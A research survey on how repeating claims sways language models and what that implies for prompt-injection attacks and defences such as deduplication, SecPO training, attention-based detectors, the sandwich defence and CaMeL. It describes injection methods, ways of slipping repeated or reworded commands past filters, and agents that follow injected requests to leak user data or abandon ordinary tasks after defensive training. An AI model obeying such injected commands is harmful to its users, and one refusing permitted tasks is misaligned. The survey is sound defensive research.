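In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The tables in each pair described the same invented thing, such as a person or a building, but differed in one detail. One might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't know the answer from training. They had to choose between options A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter.

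To measure a source's influence, they compared the probability of an answer with and without source labels:

source preference = *P*(answer | tables with sources) − *P*(answer | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives the first date a 50% probability when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 58% when a civil registry supplies the first table and a social media user the second, the model prefers the registry by 8 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any general preference for one of the dates. The researchers also showed the tables in every order and averaged the results. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

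The researchers then gave the social media side an advantage in one of three ways. Two users each supplied an identical table, one user supplied the same table twice, or a single table named two users above it. The government agency always supplied one conflicting table. This is how far the preference shifted, on average, compared with one table from one user:

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
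|---|---|---|
| One user | (baseline) | 30.0 points |
| Two users | 6.2 points | 33.9 points |

A second table had a large effect with or without a second user, while a second user added only about 4 to 6 points. All 13 models favored social media over the government when the table appeared twice. When two users shared one table, the models still favored the government.

The models responded differently when two users shared a table than when they had one each, and a second table from the same user also swayed them. A model that counted sources would show neither effect. However, the two users' tables matched word for word, so a careful reader might suspect that one had copied the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much independent agreement would add. The 30-point shift when one user repeats a claim is more clearly a mistake.

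That shift is larger than we would expect if the models chose each answer in proportion to the number of tables supporting it. A second table would raise an answer's support from a half to two thirds, or about 17 percentage points. A model that always trusted the table in a favourite position would shift by the same amount, because the repeated claim would fill two of the three positions.

Literal copying doesn't easily explain the result, because the models answered with a letter rather than the date in the table. Attention fits the result better, since a second table adds another full set of relevant words while a second username adds very few, but Schuster and colleagues didn't measure attention.

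Source labels still had some influence. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither side had a source. But repeated information with no source usually beat information that appeared once with a named source.

The researchers also tried telling the models to assess the credibility of each source, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This reduced the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, returned to its original ranking of sources. In the Qwen models, the instruction reduced the effect of one user's duplicate table more than that of two users' matching tables, so these models could make some use of the source names when told to. Further training worked better than the instruction.

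### Paraphrases or distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used real web text instead of tables. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages that support one answer or the other. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all opposed the answer it gave when it saw no passages. Either the passages were distinct, or a GPT-4o model had produced them by rewording a single passage. The table shows how often the answer flipped and how many passages it took on average to flip it.

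| Model | Flips, distinct | Flips, paraphrased | Passages per flip, distinct | Passages per flip, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct passages did in every model, and Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. But it took more paraphrases than distinct passages to flip each answer. In Llama, distinct passages worked better when there were only one or two, and paraphrases worked better when there were more.

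The distinct passages may have run out. The questions had an average of about 4.6 passages on each side, while GPT-4o could write as many paraphrases as the test needed. Suppose paraphrases flipped as many answers as distinct passages did, just as quickly, and then flipped some more. Those extra flips would have taken an average of 5.7 paraphrases in DeepSeek and between 5.3 and 8.4 in the other models, which is more than the average number of distinct passages available.

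The whole advantage of paraphrases could therefore come from questions with too few distinct passages. The advantage would disappear if additional passages had flipped about a fifth to a third of the answers that had not yet changed. This explanation fits the early crossover in Llama less well, since many questions should still have had unused passages after two. But some would have run out by then, because a question needed only one passage on each side to enter the dataset.

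The passages also varied in quality. An automatic judge rated three quarters of them as weak, and one of the published examples is a line from a bibliography. A clean rewording of one good passage could well persuade a model more than another real passage would. With 200 questions, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 points in any one model, although the gaps all went the same way.

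Paraphrases lost some of their advantage when the prompt already contained one passage on each side. Models then changed their answers less often. Llama responded more to distinct passages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

Ross and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. Exact copies and paraphrases of a document did not significantly improve the accuracy of models' answers, but documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, improved it by 17% to 47%. Ross tested whether a model gave the right answer, while Naphade tested whether it abandoned its original answer. A second copy may do little to help a model find an answer that the first copy already contains.

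### The same words in one record or four

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) avoided the supply problem in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* by comparing equal numbers of passages. Each prompt began with two passages on one side of a disputed question and one on the other. The researchers then strengthened the weaker side with either three exact copies of its passage or three different passages of the same length. The table shows how much more often models chose that side, in percentage points, on 138 questions with evidence from the web.

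| Model | Three copies added | Three distinct passages added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.1 | 53.4 |

Distinct passages were more persuasive than copies, as sound inference requires. But across this set and another of 101 claims with human-labelled evidence, copies still had about 70% to 96% of the effect of distinct passages. The difference was statistically clear in five of the eight comparisons. Larger models weren't more resistant to copies, which shifted the choices of two models with 14 billion parameters by 31 to 52 points.

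These results are evidence against the general pattern Naphade's figures suggest, that repetition is more persuasive than independent support. But the two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues used exact copies instead of paraphrases.

Like Schuster's team, Liu and colleagues found that instructions were of limited use. They labelled which passages were identical and told the models to count duplicates only once. This reduced the copies' effect by about 10 points in Mistral-7B. On the human-labelled set, it also reduced the effect by about 6 points in Qwen3-4B, and by 5 and 9 points in the two 14-billion-parameter models. Elsewhere it did little or slightly increased the effect.

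Models may fail to discount copies partly because they have trouble identifying which records share a source. In a separate test, the prompt listed which records came from which source, and three models were asked whether two records shared one. They were right 50% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced the list with a tally of two sources against one, the models picked the side with more sources 75% to 100% of the time. But when the same tally accompanied a factual question, they followed it only 53% to 57% of the time.

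Liu and colleagues also presented the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four records of 40 words each. Using four records raised the probability of the side the evidence supported by 10 to 33 points when all the words came from one document, and by 9 to 32 points when they came from four. Dividing one source into four records therefore helped about as much as keeping four sources separate.

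Attention share doesn't predict this, because the evidence contained the same words either way. But dividing the evidence into four records also adds labels and punctuation, so the researchers ran a control in which both versions had six slots with identical labels. The evidence filled either one of the four slots on its side, leaving three empty, or all four. The gain from dividing it shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points and was statistically clear in 12 of 16 comparisons. The empty slots still carried labels for the side they supported, so they may have influenced the model too.

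A further test, with 48 pairs of invented products, more closely resembled web marketing. One set of evidence restated a single promotional brief in four genres, and the other described four separate sources, including a laboratory test and a user panel. Splitting the promotional text into four records raised support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. Splitting the independent evidence raised support by 3 to 16 points in three models and lowered it by 4 in Qwen3-8B. In every model except Mistral-7B, splitting helped the promotional text more than the independent evidence.

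The order of the records makes these averages hard to interpret, because large, opposite effects can average out to nearly zero. For Qwen3-8B, dividing the independent evidence raised support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other.

### Repeated claims in long inputs

Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, tested repetition in documents of about 5,000 words. They inserted three incompatible statements into Wikipedia text, each giving a different invented name for the same thing, such as the capital of the fictional country Xaltruvia. Each statement appeared one, two or five times, with its copies next to one another. The researchers then checked which name the model assigned the highest probability.

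They report the effect of repetition as an odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds are that a model chooses a statement when it is repeated. If the three statements are equally likely at first, each has odds of 1:2. An odds ratio of 5 would raise the repeated statement's odds to 5:2, or a 71% chance.

| Model | 2 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 5.6 |
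| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The second copy made a large difference, and three more added much less. Under the softmax formula, going from two copies to five would multiply the odds of attention by 2.5. The odds of choosing the statement fell in two models and grew by less than that in the rest. If each additional copy had counted as equally strong independent evidence, the odds ratio for five copies would have been above 120 even in the least affected model.

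This pattern could help explain why attack success stayed flat in the peer-review experiment by Zhu and colleagues and in *TracLLM*, which both started at three copies. But the comparison with attention is rough. Kurfalı and Östling scored only which name came first, so a small change in probability could cause a large change in the odds of choosing it. The ratios in the table also apply to one arrangement, with the statements together at the start of the document.

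This task suits copying circuits better than the table task does, because the model had to output the repeated name. An induction head could match the wording of the question to the statement and copy the name that followed. Because the test used only identical copies, it cannot distinguish this copying from a response to the statement's meaning.

In another test by Liu and colleagues, the effect of repeating a wrong answer varied widely across models. For each of 47 factual questions, two sources gave the right answer and one gave a wrong answer. When the wrong answer appeared eight times instead of once, accuracy fell by 27 points in Phi-4-mini and 4 in Qwen3-4B. It fell by about 1 point in Qwen3-8B, which could be chance.

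A statement's position could outweigh repetition. When the three statements were spaced out near the end of the document, Gemma-2-27B chose the last one 96% of the time. In that layout, repeating the first statement five times multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by only about 1.4. Other models favoured different positions, and no single rule fitted all of them.

More capable models may avoid the problem by detecting the contradiction. In a pilot with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected it and usually declined to choose. The smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano rarely mentioned it and favoured a statement that appeared five times.

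Newer models aren't necessarily better at pointing out conflicting information. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, tested 12 models, including some from the GPT-5 family, on news articles that gave conflicting names for a person such as a band's singer. When the text was about 1,000 words long, the models nearly always gave one name without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that request. The study compared languages and didn't test repetition.

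Discussing both studies, Kurfalı (2026) points out in *Conflict Blindness* that models' answers don't show why the conflict disappears. A model might never represent the conflict internally, might represent it and then lose it, or might represent it but let something like repetition or position override it. Only the last explanation gives repetition a direct role, and nobody has yet tested any of the three.

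### From facts to commands

In all these experiments, the model was supposed to use the passages, but it should ignore a command injected into a web page, however many sources repeat it. Such a command also competes with the user's request, whereas a repeated fact competes with another fact.

The gain from repetition also depends on the starting probability. If repetition raises a fact's chance of acceptance from 50% to 80%, the odds quadruple from 1:1 to 4:1. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested in plain text worked 3.9% of the time, and quadrupling those odds would raise the success rate to about 14%. That would be a significant gain for an attacker, but most attempts would still fail. This estimate assumes that repetition changes the odds of obeying a command as much as it changes the odds of accepting a fact, which is unknown.

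The results probably apply best to injections that work by making a claim, such as the wrong answers in *TracLLM*. Even then, the model may have a reason for suspicion that it lacked in the fact experiments, since a duplicate table about Sarah Kim looks like a harmless error and a thousand comments saying that a script is safe do not.

Most of these tests also forced the model to choose from a short list. Schuster and colleagues added a "can't be answered" option in a test without repetition. Most of the models rarely chose it, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it a probability of 59% when the tables had no sources. Liu and colleagues let three models write a short answer, and repetition still shifted between 16% and 21% of their choices towards the repeated claim. But a model's written answer matched its choice from the list in only 64% to 77% of trials.

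The scoring method can greatly change the measured size of the effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, five copies had an odds ratio of 2.3 when Kurfalı and Östling compared probabilities, but 138 when they used written answers that named only one option. Both figures show an advantage for repetition, but the second makes the model look far more vulnerable.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning helps. When Naphade asked models to reason step by step, their probabilities changed by less than half a point on average. But the models had already answered by then, so the reasoning may only have justified their first choice. Nearly all the models in these experiments were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, and an assistant that reasons before acting might handle repeated claims differently.

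For commands, the closest evidence is the finding by Laddha and colleagues that models tend to follow the larger of two groups of sources. But every extra source in that experiment also added another request to the text, so the experiment can't show whether the extra sources or the repetition swayed the models.

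## Which defences address the effect of repetition

Suppose one copy of the hidden line in the boot review works 4% of the time and eight copies work 12% of the time. Deleting the extra copies would cut the rate to 4%. A general defence that stops nine attacks in ten would cut it to 1.2%, even though eight copies would still work three times as often as one. Since repetition seems to have a modest and inconsistent effect on injections, removing that effect won't necessarily protect the user best.

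### Filtering the text before the model reads it

A simple program can split a web page into sentences and delete any sentence that has already appeared. The assistant then receives one copy of the hidden line instead of four. This should work whichever explanation of repetition is right, because copies that never reach the model can't draw attention, give induction heads a match or look like extra evidence. The remaining copy still reaches the model and may be enough to sway it.

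Exact matching misses copies of the command that the attacker has reworded or translated. The program could instead convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and delete sentences whose lists are too similar. But a filter strict enough to catch paraphrases also deletes sentences that honest pages need.

Honest sources also repeat each other. Newspapers print the same agency report, email replies quote the message they answer, and two identical lines on a bank statement may record two separate payments. Schuster and colleagues note that deduplication would have solved the problem in their experiment, where the repeated tables matched exactly. They argue that it would be harder in a real search system, and inappropriate if it ignored who said what. If a civil registry and a social media user give the same date, deleting the registry's version loses the better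 source.

Liu, Zhou and Wang propose grouping records by origin instead. A separate process first decides which records get their evidence for a claim from the same source. Within each group, the program deletes exact copies, keeps passages that add something, and gives the model one combined record. In the mathematical version, the total evidence is

*E* = Σ *a*(*G*)

The sum is over groups, and each term *a*(*G*) depends only on the distinct passages in group *G* and is at most *B*. Adding another copy of a passage already in the group doesn't change the sum. A paraphrase may change the group's contribution but can't add a second one.

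This protection depends on correct grouping. Mistakenly putting eight copies in eight groups can change the total by up to 7*B*, and merging four different, independent passages into one group can change it by up to 5*B*. Deleting too much is also harmful. In the experiments on disputed questions, including four passages from a document instead of one raised support for its side by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

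Text alone can't always reveal the right groups. Two identical boot reviews might come from one shop owner with two accounts, or from two customers who each tested the boots and used the same stock phrase. To tell these cases apart, the program would need other information, such as who registered the accounts. Liu, Zhou and Wang supplied the groups in their experiments and did not test a method for finding them. They also tested evidence, not commands. Limiting how much a group counts makes sense for reviews, but it may not stop a command, because a single copy can be enough to make the model send an email.

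Other filters try to find and delete the injection itself. In *LongPIBench*, Liu and colleagues tested two programs together on long documents. DataSentinel decides whether a document contains an injection, and PromptLocate finds the passage to remove. Across four tasks, the combination reduced average attack success from 98% to 45%, more than any of the five other preventive methods. But DataSentinel flagged 54% to 100% of the clean documents, depending on the task.

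Repetition can help an attacker get past such a filter even if it has no effect on the model. If the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each injection, at least one of eight will get through 57% of the time. A filter that catches one verbatim copy will probably catch the others, so the attacker gains more from varying the wording. Unit 42 suggested this motive for the 24 injection attempts on the scam page.

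Code is easier to filter because comments don't affect what a program does. Cloudflare recommends deleting all comments before a model reviews a script. This removes reassuring notices in any wording or language, which deduplication can't do. Cloudflare calls the step "trivial but highly effective", though it did not report testing it separately. An attacker could still put the reassurance in variable names, so the company also suggests replacing these with neutral ones. Neither step would help much with the largest scripts, most of which the models missed even without planted comments.

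A program could delete text on a web page that visitors can't see, which would remove all four hidden lines from the boot review. It would leave injections in visible text, such as a customer's comment. It could also miss the font trick that Xiong and colleagues used, because visitors see text there, but the words differ from those the model reads.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. They started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and called them the teacher and the student. The teacher stays fixed while the student learns. Each training example has two versions. Prompt *U* contains two conflicting tables from different sources, and prompt *R* contains the same tables with one of them repeated. Training tries to minimise

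*L* = *λD*(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*U*)) + (1 − *λ*)*D*(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*R*))

*T* and *S* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two possible answers. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two sets of probabilities match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if repetition moves its answer away from the one the teacher gave without repetition. Schuster and colleagues set *λ* to 0.2, so the second term has four times the weight of the first.

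For example, suppose the teacher gives the registry's date a 60% probability. The student gives the same probability on prompt *U*, so the first term is zero. When the social media table appears twice, the student's probability drops to 30%, so the second term is 0.8 × (0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.57), or about 0.15. Training reduces this term by raising the student's probability back towards 60%.

The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables about 12 invented subjects, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. They then trained it for another 200 steps on the first term alone, to preserve its original preferences between sources. They tested it on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

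| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Government against no source** | | |
| Preference for government without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Shift caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| **Government against social media** | | |
| Preference for government without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Shift caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

When the government's claim competed with one that had no source, training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference. Before training, repeating a social media claim left the model favouring it over the government's by about 30 points. After training, the model slightly favoured the government's claim despite the repetition. The trained model also received a prompt asking it to consider the sources, so the improvement doesn't come from training alone.

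The method could be adapted to injections by using one copy of a command in prompt *U* and eight in prompt *R*. But this would only teach the model to treat eight copies like one, so a model that obeyed one copy would learn to obey eight. The training could even make an attack more successful if it removed the rise in detection that Cloudflare found at 1,000 comments. A better target is the model's response to a page with no injection.

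### Training a model to separate instructions from data

SecAlign, a training method from 2025, and its successor Meta-SecAlign teach a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore commands in untrusted text. In each training example, the developer puts the untrusted text in a separate role and adds an unrelated instruction at its beginning or end. The example also has a good response, which answers the user, and a bad one, which follows the added instruction. Training makes the good response more likely than the bad one.

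The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign held attacks to 1% or less on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but let 78% through on the long documents in *LongPIBench*. On the synthetic papers for peer review, Liu and colleagues used an injection that posed as a message from the conference organisers, and it succeeded in all 100 cases. Injections also succeeded with every résumé, 71% of the code reviews and 40% of the email threads. The researchers caution that the 70-billion-parameter version may do better. The test did not vary the number of copies of the injection.

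Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign: its training attacks are too easy, and its loss uses the wrong point of comparison. The loss is

−log *σ*(*β*[*r*(good) − *r*(bad)])

where *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. For a response *y*,

*r*(*y*) = log [*π*(*y* | attacked input) / *π*₀(*y* | attacked input)]

Here *π* is the probability from the model in training and *π*₀ the probability from the original, undefended model. Training therefore compares the new model with the original, which often follows injected instructions, and keeps the new model's behaviour close to it.

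SecPO changes only the denominator, to *π*₀(*y* | clean input). The two *r* values are now equal when the new model, with the injection present, prefers the good response exactly as strongly as the original model did without it. For any single example, this changes the size of the training step but not its direction, and the step becomes larger when the injection strongly affected the original model.

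The researchers made the training attacks harder by having another language model rewrite each injection over 30 rounds, with eight attempts per round, keeping the most effective version each time. In one published example, the rewritten injection repeats the user's request word for word, then adds an extra task under the heading "System Note".

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
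| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| With harder attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| With harder attacks and the SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

These are the shares of test cases that an automated attacker could break within 800 attempts. Both changes helped, and average scores on ordinary tasks stayed almost the same. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's instruction file described an unrelated piece of code as required for the tests to pass.

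The study also includes a partial test of repeated injections. DTaP, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, has 123 cases with injections in at least two places. In one of them, the results of three tools all contain the same request to send the user's email and postal addresses to the attacker. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign sent them, and the one trained with SecPO did not. Subtracting these cases from the totals gives the rates for the rest of the benchmark:

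| Qwen3.6-27B | 123 cases with several injections | 1,715 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 33.3% | 46.8% |
| SecPO | 3.3% | 7.9% |

Attacks succeeded no more often in cases with several injections than in the other cases, even on the undefended model. But the two groups contain different tasks, and the injections in a case aren't necessarily copies of each other. Chen, Peng and colleagues didn't run the same cases with a single injection, so the figures don't isolate the effect of repetition. They do suggest that SecPO's protection doesn't drop sharply when a command appears in several tool results.

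SecPO's target is the response to the clean page, which is the same however many copies the attacker adds, so in principle it suits repeated injections well. But each training example contains only one injected passage, so a model might not learn to resist a page with fifty copies. Adding such pages to the training data would be straightforward.

ASIDE, a 2025 design by Egor Zverev and colleagues, builds the separation between instructions and data into the model's input. It applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers that represents each token of data, so the word "send" on a web page starts out with different numbers from "send" in a user's request. The rotation marks every copy of a command in the data, whatever its style. This should make it harder for an injection to pass as a user's request, but the model still has to learn what the mark means during training, and a marked command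 can still draw the model's attention.

### When the training attacks repeat each other

Developers often use automated tools to collect attacks for training, and these tools can produce thousands of versions of the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 simulated agent tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found a working injection for 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer for 33%. PISmith also produced more successful injections in total (7,132 compared with 4,282).

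The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the actions it took without an injection. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tested each trained model with three new attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

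| Model and training | PISmith's injections | RL-Hammer's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The model was easier to hijack with the larger collection in three of the four comparisons. But each task is worth 2.5 points, so three of the gaps are only one or two tasks. The largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, which is suggestive but could still be chance.

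"Easier to hijack" also means easier than after training on the smaller collection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Training on near-identical attacks therefore still seems better than no training.

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's collection was larger mainly because the tool reused a few strategies on more tasks. Both tools try to encourage variety by measuring differences in wording or the randomness of word choice, but RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

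To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to basic strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies accounted for attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the first two measurements. The researchers' own tool, which earns a larger reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar strategy, reached about 0.6. When an automated attacker kept rewriting its attacks, at most 10% succeeded against agents trained with the researchers' full system. That system also changes how the agent learns, so this result alone doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

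The repetition here is across training examples rather than within one web page, so the lesson for repeated injections is indirect. Training on thousands of attacks that each state a command once may do little to prepare a model for a page that states the same command fifty times. If Ye and colleagues are right that models mostly memorise attacks instead of recognising where text comes from, developers would need to include repeated commands in training.

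Training against injections can also make a model less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning and about 16% after supervised training. He et al. suggest that models may learn to abandon a task whenever the data contains something that looks like an instruction. Abandoning the task would protect against any number of copies of an injected instruction, but it would also leave the user's task unfinished.

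### Detecting an attack from attention

Many detectors refuse any input that contains an injection, including ones the model would have ignored. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to refuse only when the injection is likely to work. For each attention head, they take the attention from the last token of the prompt and calculate

*ρ* = *I* / (*I* + *D*)

where *I* is the attention on the developer's instruction and *D* is the attention on the untrusted data. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) They feed the ratios from all the heads to two simple classifiers. One estimates whether the data contains an injection, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. The system refuses only if both answers are yes.

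The researchers report almost perfect detection of injections on six open models, with far fewer needless refusals. The calculation uses attention that the model already computes before it generates its first word, so it needs no extra model call. But the defender must be able to see the attention weights and know which tokens are data. A company that uses a model through another company's servers usually can't see those weights.

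According to the softmax formula, each added copy of the injection would lower *ρ*. Suppose that in one head the exponentials add up to 3 for the instruction, 6 for the harmless page and 1 for each copy of the injection. Then *ρ* is 0.33 with no injection, 0.30 with one copy and 0.18 with eight. Repetition should therefore make the injection easier to detect. However, a clean page just over twice as long would also lower *ρ* to about 0.19, if its text gets the same scores, so the classifiers have to rely on heads that give little attention to ordinary text.

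Long documents cause problems for Attention Tracker, the detector that Hung and colleagues built on the distraction effect. On *LongPIBench*, it flagged between 23% and 43% of clean documents as attacks, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of real ones. Other detectors did worse. Two classified every clean paper, résumé, email thread and code review as an attack, and two others missed every injection.

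Repeated injections might also cause errors in the classifier that predicts whether the model will obey. If eight copies draw more attention but work no better than one, as in several of the experiments on copy counts, a classifier trained on single copies could predict obedience too often. The system would then refuse pages the model could have handled safely. Including repeated injections in the classifier's training data would address this.

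In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey give a more general reason for caution. They argue that detectors based on a model's internal state measure different things: whether an injection is present, whether the model recognises it, or whether it affects the answer. They didn't test BASIS, but they did test two methods besides the attention, role and injection classifiers described earlier. One is a probe trained to tell whether an agent has encountered an injection. On Gemma, it ranked successful attacks as more suspicious than clean prompts 86% of the time, but failed attacks only 62% of the time. The other looks for words that the model seems ready to use, such as those related to an attack. On Gemma, it scored 52% on successful attacks, little better than chance, but 79% on failed ones.

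This supports BASIS's separation of the two questions, but predicting obedience seems the harder one. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, in which probes for whether an injection was present scored 96% to 98% on the same kind of ranking, while probes for whether an attack succeeded scored 83% to 89%. In 47% of the cases where the probes for presence had flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did not protect the user.

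A detector can also score well by picking up a superficial difference between attacked and clean inputs. Gupta and Tembey mention a case study in which an injection's length, position or appearance could explain a probe's high score. Repetition could easily be another such difference. If the attacks in a test set contain repeated sentences and the clean pages don't, a probe can score well by detecting duplicates, then miss an injection that appears only once or flag a clean page that repeats a notice. A fair test would include clean pages with repeated harmless text.

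### Repeating the trusted instruction

A defender can use repetition too. In the sandwich defence, the application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the page about boots sits between two copies of "summarise this review". The extra copy should draw attention back to the request. Lavrenko found that a second copy of a trusted instruction can improve compliance, but that experiment involved no attack.

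The method gives only small gains against injections. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. A reminder after each tool result reduced attack success from 13.3% to 10.0% (from 32 to 24 of 240 attacks), which could be chance. The agent finished the user's task in 71% of attacked runs, up from 64%. The reminder may therefore do more to keep the agent on its task than to stop it from obeying the attacker. It increased token use by 16%.

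The sandwich defence did even less in long documents. In *LongPIBench*, attack success stayed at 100% for peer reviews and fell from 100% to 96% for résumés, 97% to 95% for emails and 94% to 92% for code reviews. These reductions are small enough to be chance. On the older benchmark that Liu, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2023, success fell from 67% to 61%, and on two other benchmarks it barely changed.

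Chen, Peng and colleagues repeated the user's request in all their AgentDojo tests. When this was the only defence, a fixed injection still worked 27% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, and an attacker with 800 attempts succeeded in 81% of cases.

None of these tests repeat both the request and the injection. On the attention view, repeating both favours the attacker. Suppose the request gets three times as much attention as one copy of the injection. Eight copies of the injection would then get more than two and a half times as much attention as the request, and the application would need eight copies of the request to restore the original ratio. A web page has plenty of room for extra copies, while the application pays for every added token. The defender's remaining advantages are the request's role label and the choice of where to put the request.

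The reminder can also conflict with filters. When Chen, Li and colleagues combined it with CommandSans, a program that removes text resembling commands from tool results, CommandSans deleted the reminder. In one banking task, it did so in all 13 tool results. The researchers fixed this by cleaning only the outside text and adding the reminder afterwards. Deduplication programs require the same precaution because the reminder is a deliberate duplicate.

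### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

If nobody is sure why repetition sways a model, it may be safer to limit the damage a swayed model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break its security rules.

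If the user asks the assistant to find the price of the boots and email it to a friend, the program contains one email, to the friend. A hidden command to email someone else can't add a step, however often it is repeated, because the planning model never receives the page.

Chen, Li and colleagues found this protection expensive. On the same AgentDojo tasks as before, with 40 ordinary runs and 240 attacked runs for each defence, they measured:

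| | No defence | CaMeL | Delimiters and ToolFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 80.0% | 30.0% | 77.5% |
| User's task completed under attack | 63.8% | 27.1% | 75.0% |
| Attack success | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Tokens used | 1.00× | 4.86× | 0.60× |
| Time per ordinary task | 15 s | 143 s | 23 s |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. In the attacked runs, it never made a tool call that could change anything outside the conversation, such as sending a message or editing a file. The undefended agent made such a call, or carried out the attacker's goal, in 54% of runs. Some of CaMeL's security in this test may therefore come from the agent doing very little. The tests used one model and the researchers' own set-up, and a model that writes better plans might complete more tasks.

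The last column shows a lighter combination, which marks the boundaries of outside text and restricts the agent's tools. With it, the agent stayed nearly as useful as with no defence and used fewer tokens. But when the researchers wrote attacks specifically for this combination, 8 of 100 succeeded. Restricting tools makes the number of copies irrelevant only when the injected command needs a tool the agent doesn't have. If the user's task involves email, the agent still has the email tool, and an injected command could get the agent to use it.

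The six kinds of attack in these tests included plain commands, fake system messages and instructions that named a particular tool, but not repeated commands. This omission matters less for CaMeL than for the other defences, because CaMeL's protection against unauthorised actions doesn't depend on how strongly the page sways a model.

Repetition can still affect what the assistant tells the user. CaMeL's second model has to read the boot page, and the hidden lines could change the price it extracts or the summary it writes. If the attacker only wants the summary to recommend a shop, no forbidden action takes place and the software has nothing to block.
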